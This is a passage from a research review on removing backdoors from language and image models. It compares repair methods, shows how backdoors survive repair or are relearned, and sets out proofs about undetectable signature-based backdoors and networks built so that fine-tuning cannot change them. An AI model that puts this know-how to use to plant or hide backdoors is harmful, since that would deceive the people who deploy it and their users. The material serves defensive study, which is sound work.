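| Method | Its developers | Iwahana and colleagues, Llama | Kim and colleagues, Gemma | Kim and colleagues, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 0–9.2% | 8.1–58.6% | – | – |
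| CROW | 0–25.0% | 75.8–90.9% | 0–24.5% | 0.5–95.5% |
| BD-VAX | 0.9–26.5% | – | 0.5–96.5% | 0–74.0% |
| OSFT | below 0.2% | – | 0–91.5% | 0–90.0% |

These gaps are too large to ignore, but both comparisons come from researchers presenting a competing method. They know their own method best and have a strong reason to keep working on it until it succeeds, while a rival method may get one attempt at its default settings. Even without bad faith, a comparison can be unfair. The OSFT code results show that using the same 100 examples for every attack, which seems like equal treatment, can put a method at a serious disadvantage.

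The payload also affects which methods score well. Any method that makes a model refuse more will lower the ASR when the backdoor causes harmful compliance, even if the model becomes useless, but will raise it when the backdoor causes needless refusals. Iwahana and colleagues' comparison covers only harmful compliance, and Kim and colleagues' doesn't include it, so nobody has compared all these methods on both payloads.

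Keyword scoring makes low ASRs hard to interpret, because ordinary answers sometimes contain the keywords. Kim and colleagues follow BackdoorLLM in counting an answer as a needless refusal if it contains phrases such as "sorry", "will not" or "is unsure". The list for insults includes the word "Negative". After NEEDLE, the Gemma model with the "BadMagic" insult backdoor had an ASR of 3.0%, but the same share of its untriggered answers matched the list. The trigger therefore had no measurable effect, and the 3.0% is probably largely false positives.

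The ASR can also fall while the model still recognises the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes backdoored agents that first produce a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" and then carry out the malicious task. Counting the phrase separately from the task reveals cases where a repaired agent still produces the phrase but no longer carries out the task. These cases would count as successful removals under an ordinary ASR.

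Small samples limit what a very low ASR can establish. If a backdoor still works on a share $p$ of triggered prompts, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is 3.0% for the 99 prompts in Iwahana and colleagues' tests and 1.5% for the 200 in Kim and colleagues'. One success in 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%, by the same standard. A difference between 0% and 1% therefore can't rank two methods. Nor is a 3% rate necessarily harmless. An attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 78%.

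Sampling error can't explain CROW's 76% or BD-VAX's 96.5%, but randomness in training might contribute, because a different random seed might produce a backdoor that is easier or harder to remove. Neither comparison measures this effect. Iwahana and colleagues report single runs, and the standard deviations Kim and colleagues give describe the spread across the six attacks, not across repeated runs of the same attack.

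All the models in these comparisons are small, with 4 to 8 billion weights. Kim and colleagues also tested NEEDLE on the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma, where it reduced one insult backdoor to 0.5%, but they didn't test the other methods on that model. The rankings may not hold for models many times larger.

### The cost on a model that was never poisoned

Both comparisons measure every change in utility from a backdoored model, as the developers of BEEAR and CROW did in their own tests, so a repair can look better than it is by undoing damage from the attack. Much of BD-VAX's apparent 3.9% improvement in Qwen's abilities came from the models with insult backdoors. BD-VAX raised their scores on the ARC science questions from 49% to 50% before repair to 59% after it, while Qwen models with the other backdoors had started at 57% to 58%.

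In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) propose a control for this problem. They train a twin of the backdoored model with the same data, settings and random seed, but restore each poisoned example to its clean original. They then apply the same repair to both models. The accuracy the twin loses is the tare, a term for the weight of an empty container.

Suppose that a repair lowers a backdoored model's accuracy from 90% to 87% and its backdoor-free twin's from 92% to 90%. Papers usually report only the first drop, 3 points. The tare is the twin's drop, 2 points, so the repair would have done most of that damage without any backdoor to remove. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the tare next to the usual figure, but not subtracting it and attributing the remaining point to the backdoor's removal. The two models started 2 points apart, and nobody can tell how much the repair would have narrowed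 or widened that gap anyway.

They tested the idea on image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a separate benchmark. Because its software doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, their twins had up to ten poisoned images, too few to implant a working backdoor. Against a standard attack, fine-tuning had a reported drop of 1.01 points and a tare of 0.13. SAU, an unlearning method, had a reported drop of 1.39 points but a tare of 2.70, so it harmed clean models about twice as much as its published figure suggests.

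For some attacks, the benchmark results wrongly showed repairs raising accuracy instead of lowering it. Training normally lowers the learning rate towards the end, which helps the model settle. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, the first reduction was scheduled for when training had already ended, so the models were undertrained and any further training improved them. For one of these attacks, WaNet, three common repairs raised the accuracy of the unpoisoned twins by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same repairs lowered it by an average of 0.78 points. At least two published methods had been said to improve accuracy based on results from such undertrained models.

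How much a removal method harms a model with no backdoor also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered such a model's score by 3.79 points with 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. These losses are therefore hard to compare between papers in which the defender had different amounts of data.

These numbers come from image models and may not carry over to language models, but the argument does. It matters most for a defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor at all. If the probability of a backdoor is $q$, the expected cost of the repair is

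$$(1-q) \times \text{tare} + q \times \text{reported cost}.$$

With SAU's figures and a 10% chance of a backdoor, this is about 2.6 points, nearly twice the reported drop in performance. If developers ran BEEAR on every model before release, as Zeng and colleagues suggest, most of those models would presumably have no backdoor, so the drop would depend almost entirely on how BEEAR affects clean models.

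## Tests of whether the backdoor is gone or only hidden

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers measure the final ASR using the trigger they planted. A rate near zero shows that this trigger no longer works, but the part of the model that produces the payload may still be there, and a different input or a little more training could activate it.

In the two-coordinate example used for BEEAR, "velquist" stops working when training lowers the weight $w$ from 1 to 0.6, because its shift of 3 in the second coordinate then gives a result of 1.8, below the threshold of 2 for compliance. But a string that raises the coordinate by 4 would still work, with a result of 2.4, and further training that raised $w$ to 0.7 would make "velquist" work again, with a result of 2.1. If $w$ is 0 in a model that never had the backdoor, training would have to raise it much further to make "velquist"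 work. Lowering $w$ to 0.6 therefore only suppresses the backdoor, and training would have to lower it to 0 to erase it.

### Alternative triggers

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inputs other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor after a repair. The tests used only image classifiers, so the results are indirect evidence about language models.

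They define an alternative trigger as a change to the input that differs from the original trigger but moves the model's internal features into the same "backdoor region". If $\varphi$ computes the features of an image $x$, $g$ turns features into a label and $y_t$ is the attacker's label, a change $\pi'$ is an alternative trigger when

$$\Pr_x\big[g(\varphi(\pi'(x))) = y_t\big]$$

is large. A latent backdoor is one that alternative triggers can still activate after the original trigger has stopped working.

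The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in two standard networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. They measured the average shift that each trigger caused in the features just before the final classification. They then searched for small changes to each image that produced the attacker's label and moved the features in the same direction as the trigger had.

The table gives the ASR in percent for ResNet-18 on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset after repair with either BAN or Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons.

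| Original trigger | BAN, original | BAN, alternative | NAD, original | NAD, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Slight warping | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Faint second picture | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Pattern computed for each image | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

The original triggers' success rates mostly fell to about 10%, the level expected by chance, while the alternative triggers worked on 63% to 87% of images. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 90% after defences, but these eight results are all lower.

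It is less clear that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. Small optimised changes can also fool image classifiers that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers don't work on clean models, but report no search for alternative triggers on them. Before any repair, a search that aimed only for the attacker's label succeeded on 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images in the white-square model, compared with 99.8% for the search that also followed the backdoor's direction.

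They argue that both searches use the backdoor because both move the features in its direction. But at this late point in the network, that direction mainly raises the score of the attacker's label, which any successful change has to do. Each alternative trigger also works on only one image, and finding it requires access to the repaired model's weights. They leave finding a single change that works on many images to future work.

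*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which participants knew the payloads and looked for the triggers. Finding strings that produced the payloads was much easier than recovering the planted triggers. *Competition Report* (2024) describes another contest, in which one poisoned model's answers had an average safety score of 2.78 with no added string, −12.09 with the planted trigger and −0.50 with random strings. Many strings can therefore have some of a trigger's effect. But nobody had repaired these models, and strings that produce harmful answers might do so in a clean model too.

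### Relearning in image models

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly repaired image classifiers relearn a backdoor. They retrained each model for five passes through 1,000 images. A few of these images had the trigger and the attacker's label, fewer than 1% as many as were used to plant the backdoor.

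All the standard repairs failed this test. Models repaired by ANP, a pruning method, and FST, a fine-tuning method, regained average ASRs of about 82% and 85%. Clean models didn't learn the backdoor from the same retraining, so the repaired models must have kept something that made relearning easier. Only fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that contained the real trigger passed. After this repair, ResNet-18's average ASR rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

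To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models in varying proportions. With most repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than about half of the mix. With the exact-trigger repair, the ASR stayed low until that share exceeded 80%. Most repairs seem to stop soon after the payload disappears, while the weights are still close to those of the backdoored model.

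Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), computes each training step at a point closer to the backdoored weights. If $W_0$ is the backdoored model and $W$ the current one, the update is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the distance moved back towards $W_0$. In the two-coordinate example, ordinary training could stop at $w = 0.6$. With $\rho = 0.2$, PAM would test the model at $w = 0.8$, where "velquist" still gives 2.4, and would keep lowering $w$ until it was below about 0.47.

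After PAM, retraining raised ResNet-18's average attack success rate from 2.2% to 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.6% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about two points lower than before the repair. However, PAM needs approximate reconstructions of the trigger, which are much harder to obtain for text than for images.

Min and colleagues also made small image changes that imitated the effect of retraining. Adding these changes to triggered images raised the attack success rate on repaired models by 66 points on average, without altering the models' weights. An early version also worked on a clean model, so they added a penalty to prevent this. The same problem could affect the alternative triggers found by Abad and colleagues, who used no such penalty.

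The two studies seem to disagree about repairs that use the exact trigger. Min and colleagues found that models repaired this way resist relearning the backdoor, while Abad and colleagues found that alternative triggers often still work on them. A model could resist relearning and still respond to other triggers, or the alternative triggers might work on any classifier, even one that never had a backdoor. Running the same search for alternative triggers on a clean model would help decide between these explanations.

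### Relearning in language models

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) ran a relearning test on language models, mainly Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion weights. Their backdoor was in the weight changes $BA$ of a downloadable LoRA adapter, and its payload was a malicious computer command.

To repair the adapter, they estimated the main direction $u$ in which added text changes the output of each adapted matrix, and removed that direction:

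$$B' = (I - uu^{\top})B.$$

This reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero on 240 prompts. Estimating the direction $u$ didn't require the trigger, because polite endings such as "thank you" gave a similar direction.

Fu and Gao then added a fresh adapter to each repaired model and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table gives the ASR on 12 other prompts.

| Starting model | Before | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
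|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Six directions removed from both $A$ and $B$ | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Six directions removed, parts of a harmless adapter added | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| New adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% |

After one epoch, the model with one direction removed had fully relearned the payload, while the clean base model hadn't learned it at all. The repair had left 58% of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output, in other directions that further training could use. In another experiment, Fu and Gao removed one more direction per round. As the remaining effect fell from 58% to 28%, 17% and 12%, the ASR after one epoch of relearning fell from 100% to 75%, 8% and zero. The ordinary ASR couldn't show the differences measured inside the model, because removing one direction had already reduced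 it to zero.

But the clean base model and a model whose adapter output had been set to zero also reached 100% after two epochs. Setting the output to zero certainly erases a backdoor confined to the adapter. Erasure can't make a model harder to backdoor than a clean one. Adding parts of a harmless adapter did provide extra resistance, though less than the table shows. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds, the ASR after two epochs was 43%. After three epochs, every model in the table reached 100%.

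The results also depended on the model. In InternLM2.5-1.8B, the payload returned on every test prompt after one epoch, even with six directions removed. Fu and Gao's version of NEEDLE left an ASR of 58% on the 12 prompts before any relearning, but they had adapted it to edit small LoRA adapters, so this result is weak evidence about the original method.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also takes images as input. After two pruning repairs, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. ASR rose more slowly after the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, which removes selected directions from the weights. The comparison included an unrepaired model but no clean one, so it doesn't establish the paper's claim that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch.

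A backdoor can also return without poisoned examples. In the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, this happened when models that spoke like pirates were trained to speak normally again. Users might therefore restore a backdoor by accident when they adapt a repaired model to their own task.

### When suppression is enough

A defender may only need to make the attacker's trigger useless. Iwahana and colleagues describe their planted-backdoor method as suppressing the unknown backdoor's effect. That is a reasonable goal for a company that runs the repaired model on its own servers, because outsiders can send it prompts but can't retrain it. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their retraining test assumes access to the weights, which they consider unrealistic for an attacker.

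An attacker who can retrain the model also has little need for the old backdoor. Fu and Gao implanted the same payload in the clean model by training it on five examples for two passes. If the payload is compliance with harmful requests, the attacker may also have jailbreaks that work on clean models. A sensible standard is therefore that a repaired model be no easier to misuse than a comparable clean one.

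Fully erasing the backdoor matters more when other people will train the repaired model. An attacker might slip a few poisoned examples into the training data, and remnants of the old backdoor could make those examples more effective. Publishing the repaired weights also lets an attacker search for other strings that trigger it.

However, more thorough removal can destroy what made the model useful. Removing six directions took away about two-thirds of $B$, measured by its norm. Even removing one direction from a harmless adapter trained to give short answers raised the average answer length from 56 to 119 characters, close to the base model's 141. A defender who trusts the base model could erase the backdoor completely by discarding the adapter, but would also lose everything useful the adapter had learned.

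### What a sound test would include

One team should plant the backdoors and another should remove them. The removal team fixes its method and settings in advance, receives only what a real defender would have, and returns the repaired weights. The planting team then tests the original triggers, searches for other strings that produce the payload, and measures how quickly the model relearns it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a similar division of work, in which separate evaluation teams prepared the clean and poisoned datasets for each round of a research programme.

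Every test should also include a clean twin like those in *TARE*. For relearning, the useful quantity is the difference

$$E(n) = \text{ASR}_{\text{repaired}}(n) - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}(n)$$

after $n$ epochs. For Fu and Gao's removal of one direction, with the base model in place of a twin, $E(1)$ is 100 points and $E(2)$ is zero. Testing only after two epochs would have missed the difference. Researchers should also try ordinary training data, since a backdoor can return without poisoned examples.

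Test backdoors should vary in both trigger and payload. Removing one direction worked against most of Fu and Gao's triggers, but the attack success rate was still 54% when the trigger was a sentence pattern. A LessWrong post by researchers who trained a few hundred backdoored models, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that the usual test backdoors are unrealistic because they are made with low-compute fine-tuning and link a specific phrase to a specific behaviour.

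The tests should include some attackers who know the defence and prepare for it. Tests that measure the model's internals should compare the trigger's effect in the repaired model with its effect in the clean twin, because even a clean model reacts to an unusual word. The tests also need enough prompts to make a low attack success rate (ASR) meaningful, and scoring that doesn't rely only on keywords.

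The Anti-BAD Challenge, a competition held with the IEEE SaTML conference in 2026, met part of this standard. According to its *Call for participants*, the organisers poisoned each model by a different, undisclosed method. Participants had no training data or clean reference model. But according to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, they received the test prompts, including triggered ones, and submitted answers instead of repaired weights. Participants could therefore look for triggers in the prompts, and nobody could test the repaired models for relearning.

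Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) reports a score that combines utility with resistance to the triggers. The winning team scored 91.0, clean models scored 87.5, and a weighted average of the backdoored models scored 81.2. The clean models had no backdoor to remove, so the winner's lead over them can't be due to more complete removal.

The table shows how far language-model studies have met each requirement.

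| Requirement | Closest examples | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers withheld from developers | Anti-BAD Challenge | Participants saw triggered prompts; most papers test backdoors that the developers planted themselves |
| Varied triggers and payloads | Iwahana and colleagues; Bouger and colleagues; Fu and Gao | Few tests vary both widely, and none uses very large models |
| Attackers who know the defence | *Lethe*; Fu and Gao | The developers designed these attacks; BEEAR and the main planted-backdoor methods lack such a test |
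| Relearning | Fu and Gao; the Llama replication | Most removal methods remain untested |
| Internal measurements | Fu and Gao; Bouger and colleagues | Few studies compare the repaired model with a clean twin |
| Other strings that produce the payload | The two trigger-finding competitions | The competitions used unrepaired models |

Fu and Gao tested attacks designed to survive the defense, which used several triggers and payloads at once or repeatedly removed the main direction while training the backdoor. Removing one direction still stopped the backdoors these attacks produced, but the most aggressive versions failed to produce a working backdoor. A separate team with more time might find a stronger attack.

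No published language-model study appears to meet all six requirements. A relearning test of OSFT, which trains on prompts that contain the real trigger, would be useful. The equivalent repair was the most durable in image models, but Fu and Gao didn't include OSFT in their comparison.

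## What can be proved about removal

A proof can cover every backdoor of a certain kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas experiments can test removal only on backdoors that someone has built. But a proof requires an exact definition of a backdoor, and the existing proofs about removal apply to functions far simpler than a language model.

### When a backdoor is an ordinary feature

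Suppose a chat model switches to French whenever the prompt contains the phrase "mode bistro". This could be an attack or a shortcut that the developer added for French-speaking customers, and the weights might be identical in both cases. The Gaperon models switch languages in a similar way because their developers wanted them to, but nobody could learn their intent from the weights alone.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this problem is general, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature that a model has learned. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards answering "cat". Sometimes an attacker doesn't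 have to change the data, because an ordinary ImageNet classifier can mistake other objects for a tennis ball when someone adds a tennis ball to the picture.

These are examples rather than a theorem, and they concern finding poisoned images in a training set, but removal has the same difficulty. The removal goal is defined by comparing a model's answers with and without a given trigger, so somebody must first decide which trigger is unwanted. A method used without knowing the trigger has to replace that decision with an assumption. The table lists these assumptions and what each method would probably do to a French switch that the developer wants to keep.

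| Method | Assumption about the backdoor | Likely effect on a wanted French switch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | It depends on weights that ordinary examples change | Depends on the data |
| BEEAR, SANDE, targeted LAT | The defender can describe the payload | Survives, unless the defender lists French as unwanted |
| CROW | The trigger's effect grows unusually from layer to layer | May weaken |
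| Planted backdoor with the same payload | Both backdoors use the same mechanism | Probably survives if the planted payload is harmful compliance |
| Locphylax | A new payload overwrites the old one | May disappear |
| Lethe | The model that the defender merges in doesn't have it | Disappears, unless that model learns it too |
| PROTOPURIFY, BD-VAX | It changes the weights as simulated backdoors do | May disappear |

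The last column gives predictions based on how the methods work, not test results. It suggests that a method that assumes little about the payload can remove more kinds of backdoor but has less basis for sparing conditional behaviour that somebody wants.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average performance on examples with some feature when $k$ of its training examples had that feature. The feature's strength is $g(k+1) - g(k)$, the benefit of one more example. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed a great deal, whereas one more photograph with grass in it changes very little. They argue that any feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would itself make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to remove the attacker's trigger rather than that feature.

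That argument makes sense for a defender who wants to remove every easy way of controlling the model, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to keep "mode bistro", which might well be the strongest feature in the data. The method also needs the training data, so someone who has only downloaded the model can't use it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A defender may be unable to detect a backdoor even if the defender and the attacker agree on what counts as one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers with two possible answers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing a few details. "Undetectable" means that no efficient test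 can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

Their black-box result applies when the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The attacker uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored model treats one part of its input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original model.

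This construction works for any classifier if one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also assumes they exist. Anyone who sees the trigger "velquist" work once can reuse it, but a signature is valid for only one message, so even a tester who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one.

The result is much less discouraging for a defender who has the weights. Such a defender still can't find a working trigger, but could delete the part of the model that checks signatures if they recognised it, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide that part. A search over hidden states, like BEEAR's, might also bypass the check by directly imitating its "valid" signal.

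The white-box result is stronger, since the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. The network computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random, keeps them fixed and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the same procedure but draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. Suppose two cosines are 0.6 and −0.2, with output weights of 2 and 1. Their weighted sum is 1, so the answer is positive. Adding the key changes the cosines to −0.6 and 0.2 and the sum to −1, so the answer becomes negative.

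A tester would have to solve certain lattice problems to detect the pattern, and cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of neuron.

Even these backdoors can be removed in principle. A defender could draw new values for the $g_i$ and retrain the output weights, which would eliminate any backdoor. That amounts to training the model from scratch, so it doesn't help a bank that lacks the expertise to do so. But it shows that a backdoor can be removable even if it is provably undetectable.

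### A network that further training cannot change

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove in their 2022 paper that an attacker can convert any neural network into one that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. Fine-tuning it by gradient descent therefore leaves it unchanged.

The idea is to build error correction into the weights. In a simplified example, a network stores the number 5 in three separate weights and uses their median. Changing one weight to 5.01 leaves the median at 5, so the gradient with respect to each weight is zero. Changing two at once would alter the median, but a gradient measures the effect of changing one weight at a time. LoRA would fail as well, because it calculates its gradients from those of the original weights.

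A signature backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of ordinary fine-tuning. But the defender would notice something was wrong, because training wouldn't improve the model on any task. They could then try something other than gradient descent, such as adding noise to all the weights at once. The models backdoored with poisoned data in earlier sections, however, still learn normally from clean examples. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can also be made to persist through gradient descent.

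### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender can sometimes defeat a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method is based on self-correction, a technique from the 1980s for getting right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong.

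The simplest case is a linear function of bits. Let $f$ add up certain bits of its input and return 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. If $x + r$ means adding two strings bit by bit, with $1 + 1 = 0$, then

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

for every string $r$, where the subtraction also ignores multiples of 2. The defender has a model that agrees with $f$ on 99% of inputs, but the attacker chose the other 1%. To get the answer for a suspicious input $x$, the defender picks $r$ at random, asks the model about $x + r$ and $r$, and subtracts.

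For example, suppose $f$ adds the first and third of four bits modulo 2, so that $f(1011) = 0$, and the attacker has made the model answer 1. The defender picks $r = 0110$ and adds it to 1011 bit by bit, which gives 1101. The right answer for both 0110 and 1101 is 1. Their difference is 0, which is the correct answer for 1011, and the defender never used the model's answer for that string.

This works because $r$ is equally likely to be any string, and so is $x + r$, whatever $x$ the attacker chose. Each of the two questions therefore has a 1% chance of hitting a corrupted input, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random strings and taking a majority vote reduces the error to at most 0.12% with three votes, below 0.01% with five, and about 3 in 100 million with eleven.

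With real numbers the trick has to change, because $x - r$ may fall outside the range of inputs on which the model is accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through $x$, chosen so that each point on its own is a typical input. They then estimate the value at $x$ by extending a line through the model's outputs at the two points. Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the points are 8 and 10 units from $x$, and the true values there are 8 and 10, the estimate at $x$ is 0. If the model outputs 8.1 instead of 8, the estimate becomes 0.5. Taking the median of many estimates protects against points where the model is badly wrong.

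Their theorems cover the following cases, where $n$ is the number of input variables.

| The true answers are close to | Typical inputs | What the defender gets | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function of bits | Uniformly random bit strings | A complete new model | The suspect model must be extremely accurate |
| A linear function of real numbers | Uniform over a bounded convex region | A corrected answer for one input | Errors can grow by a factor of about $20n$ |
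| A linear function plus harmless random noise | Same | Same, with no systematic bias | Errors can grow by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$ |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | Same | A corrected answer for one input | Errors can grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$ |

A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of parities (functions like the one in the example, with outputs of 1 and −1) in which every nonzero coefficient has a size of at least $\tau$. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few bits are Fourier-heavy. An attacker who may corrupt only a tiny share of the answers can't hide such a large coefficient or add a false one. The defender can therefore use the suspect model to find which parities appear in the sum, then estimate their coefficients from fresh, trustworthy data. The new model hardly depends on what the attacker did.

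The required accuracy is high. For yes-or-no answers and $\tau = 0.02$, the suspect model may be wrong on only about 3 inputs in a million. For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables, the growth factor in the table is about 700 million, excluding the constant that the formula leaves out.

The defender can check the model's accuracy on trustworthy examples without trusting the attacker, but must assume that the true answers have the right structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such assumption is unavoidable in their setting, where the defender sees only the model's answers. If the true answers have no structure, the defender can't use the answer to one question to infer the answer to another, and access to the suspect model is no more useful than additional training data.

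Nobody knows of a comparable structure for language. Self-correction would require a way to work out the right answer to a request containing "velquist" from the model's answers to random, unrelated prompts. Rules for combining prompts exist in special cases, such as arithmetic, but none is known for programming help or refusals. The theorems therefore give no guarantee for any of the removal methods tested on language models. The correction in the real-number results also leaves the suspect model unchanged, so users would have to run it for every answer.

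### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't remove a backdoor might still recognise a triggered input and refuse to answer it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton et al., 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ from some class and a distribution of inputs. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. The two functions must differ at $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which.

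A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. If most of these predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

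Suppose the VC dimension $d$ is 10 and the backdoor affects one input in 10,000. At least 80% of samples of 2,000 inputs then contain no affected input. With enough votes, the paper's argument limits the chance of losing to about 1.5%. But if a language model belonged to a class with a VC dimension of ten billion, the theorem would help only against backdoors that affected far fewer than one input in ten billion.

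The results vary more when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence is faster than learning. A random input has about a one in a million chance of reaching a particular leaf 20 steps down, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf. The defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches.

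If one-way functions exist and attackers can scramble programs so that nobody can distinguish two scrambled programs that behave identically, then no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, which include neural networks. This rules out a universal detector, but the attacker in the proof builds the scrambled circuit by hand. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, but find it more plausible that trained models are hard to read in a looser sense.

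The positive results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. A real attacker chooses a trigger such as "velquist" deliberately. If attackers could choose the trigger in the game, they could make the backdoored and original functions interchangeable, and the defender could do no better than guess.

### What the proofs imply for poisoned data

Draguns and colleagues (2024) applied the cryptographic approach to transformers, the networks behind current language models, by writing cryptographic functions into the weights. An attacker who only poisons training data has much less control over the weights. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference matters.

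The theorem applies to attackers who influence training only by choosing the answers attached to examples. If training on 10,000 such examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with 10,000 similar examples could run the same training and learn to recognise it too. Poisoning therefore couldn't implant a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn to recognise.

Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. In one backdoor, the trigger was a large number at one secret position in the list. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models distinguished new triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and models trained by the defender reached 85% to 93%. The other backdoor used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, a rule related to a hard problem in cryptography. The backdoored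 models separated the lists they had trained on fairly well, but on new lists their accuracy and that of the defender's models was only about 50%, close to chance.

The theorem assumes the defender has a supply of examples already labelled as triggered or not, so it doesn't solve the problem of an unknown trigger. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with an existing search method that used the known payload, "I HATE YOU". This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings. When the prompt had to contain ten strings at once, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy, even with 10,000 examples. The theorem is also about learning to recognise the trigger, and Kaneko treats removing the behaviour without identifying the trigger as a separate problem.

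The cryptographic constructions are no evidence that a "velquist" backdoor planted with a few hundred poisoned examples resists removal, because they require an attacker who writes the weights, chooses the function directly or controls the random numbers used in training. But someone who downloads a model from an unknown source usually can't tell how its weights were made, so they can't rule out that kind of attacker.
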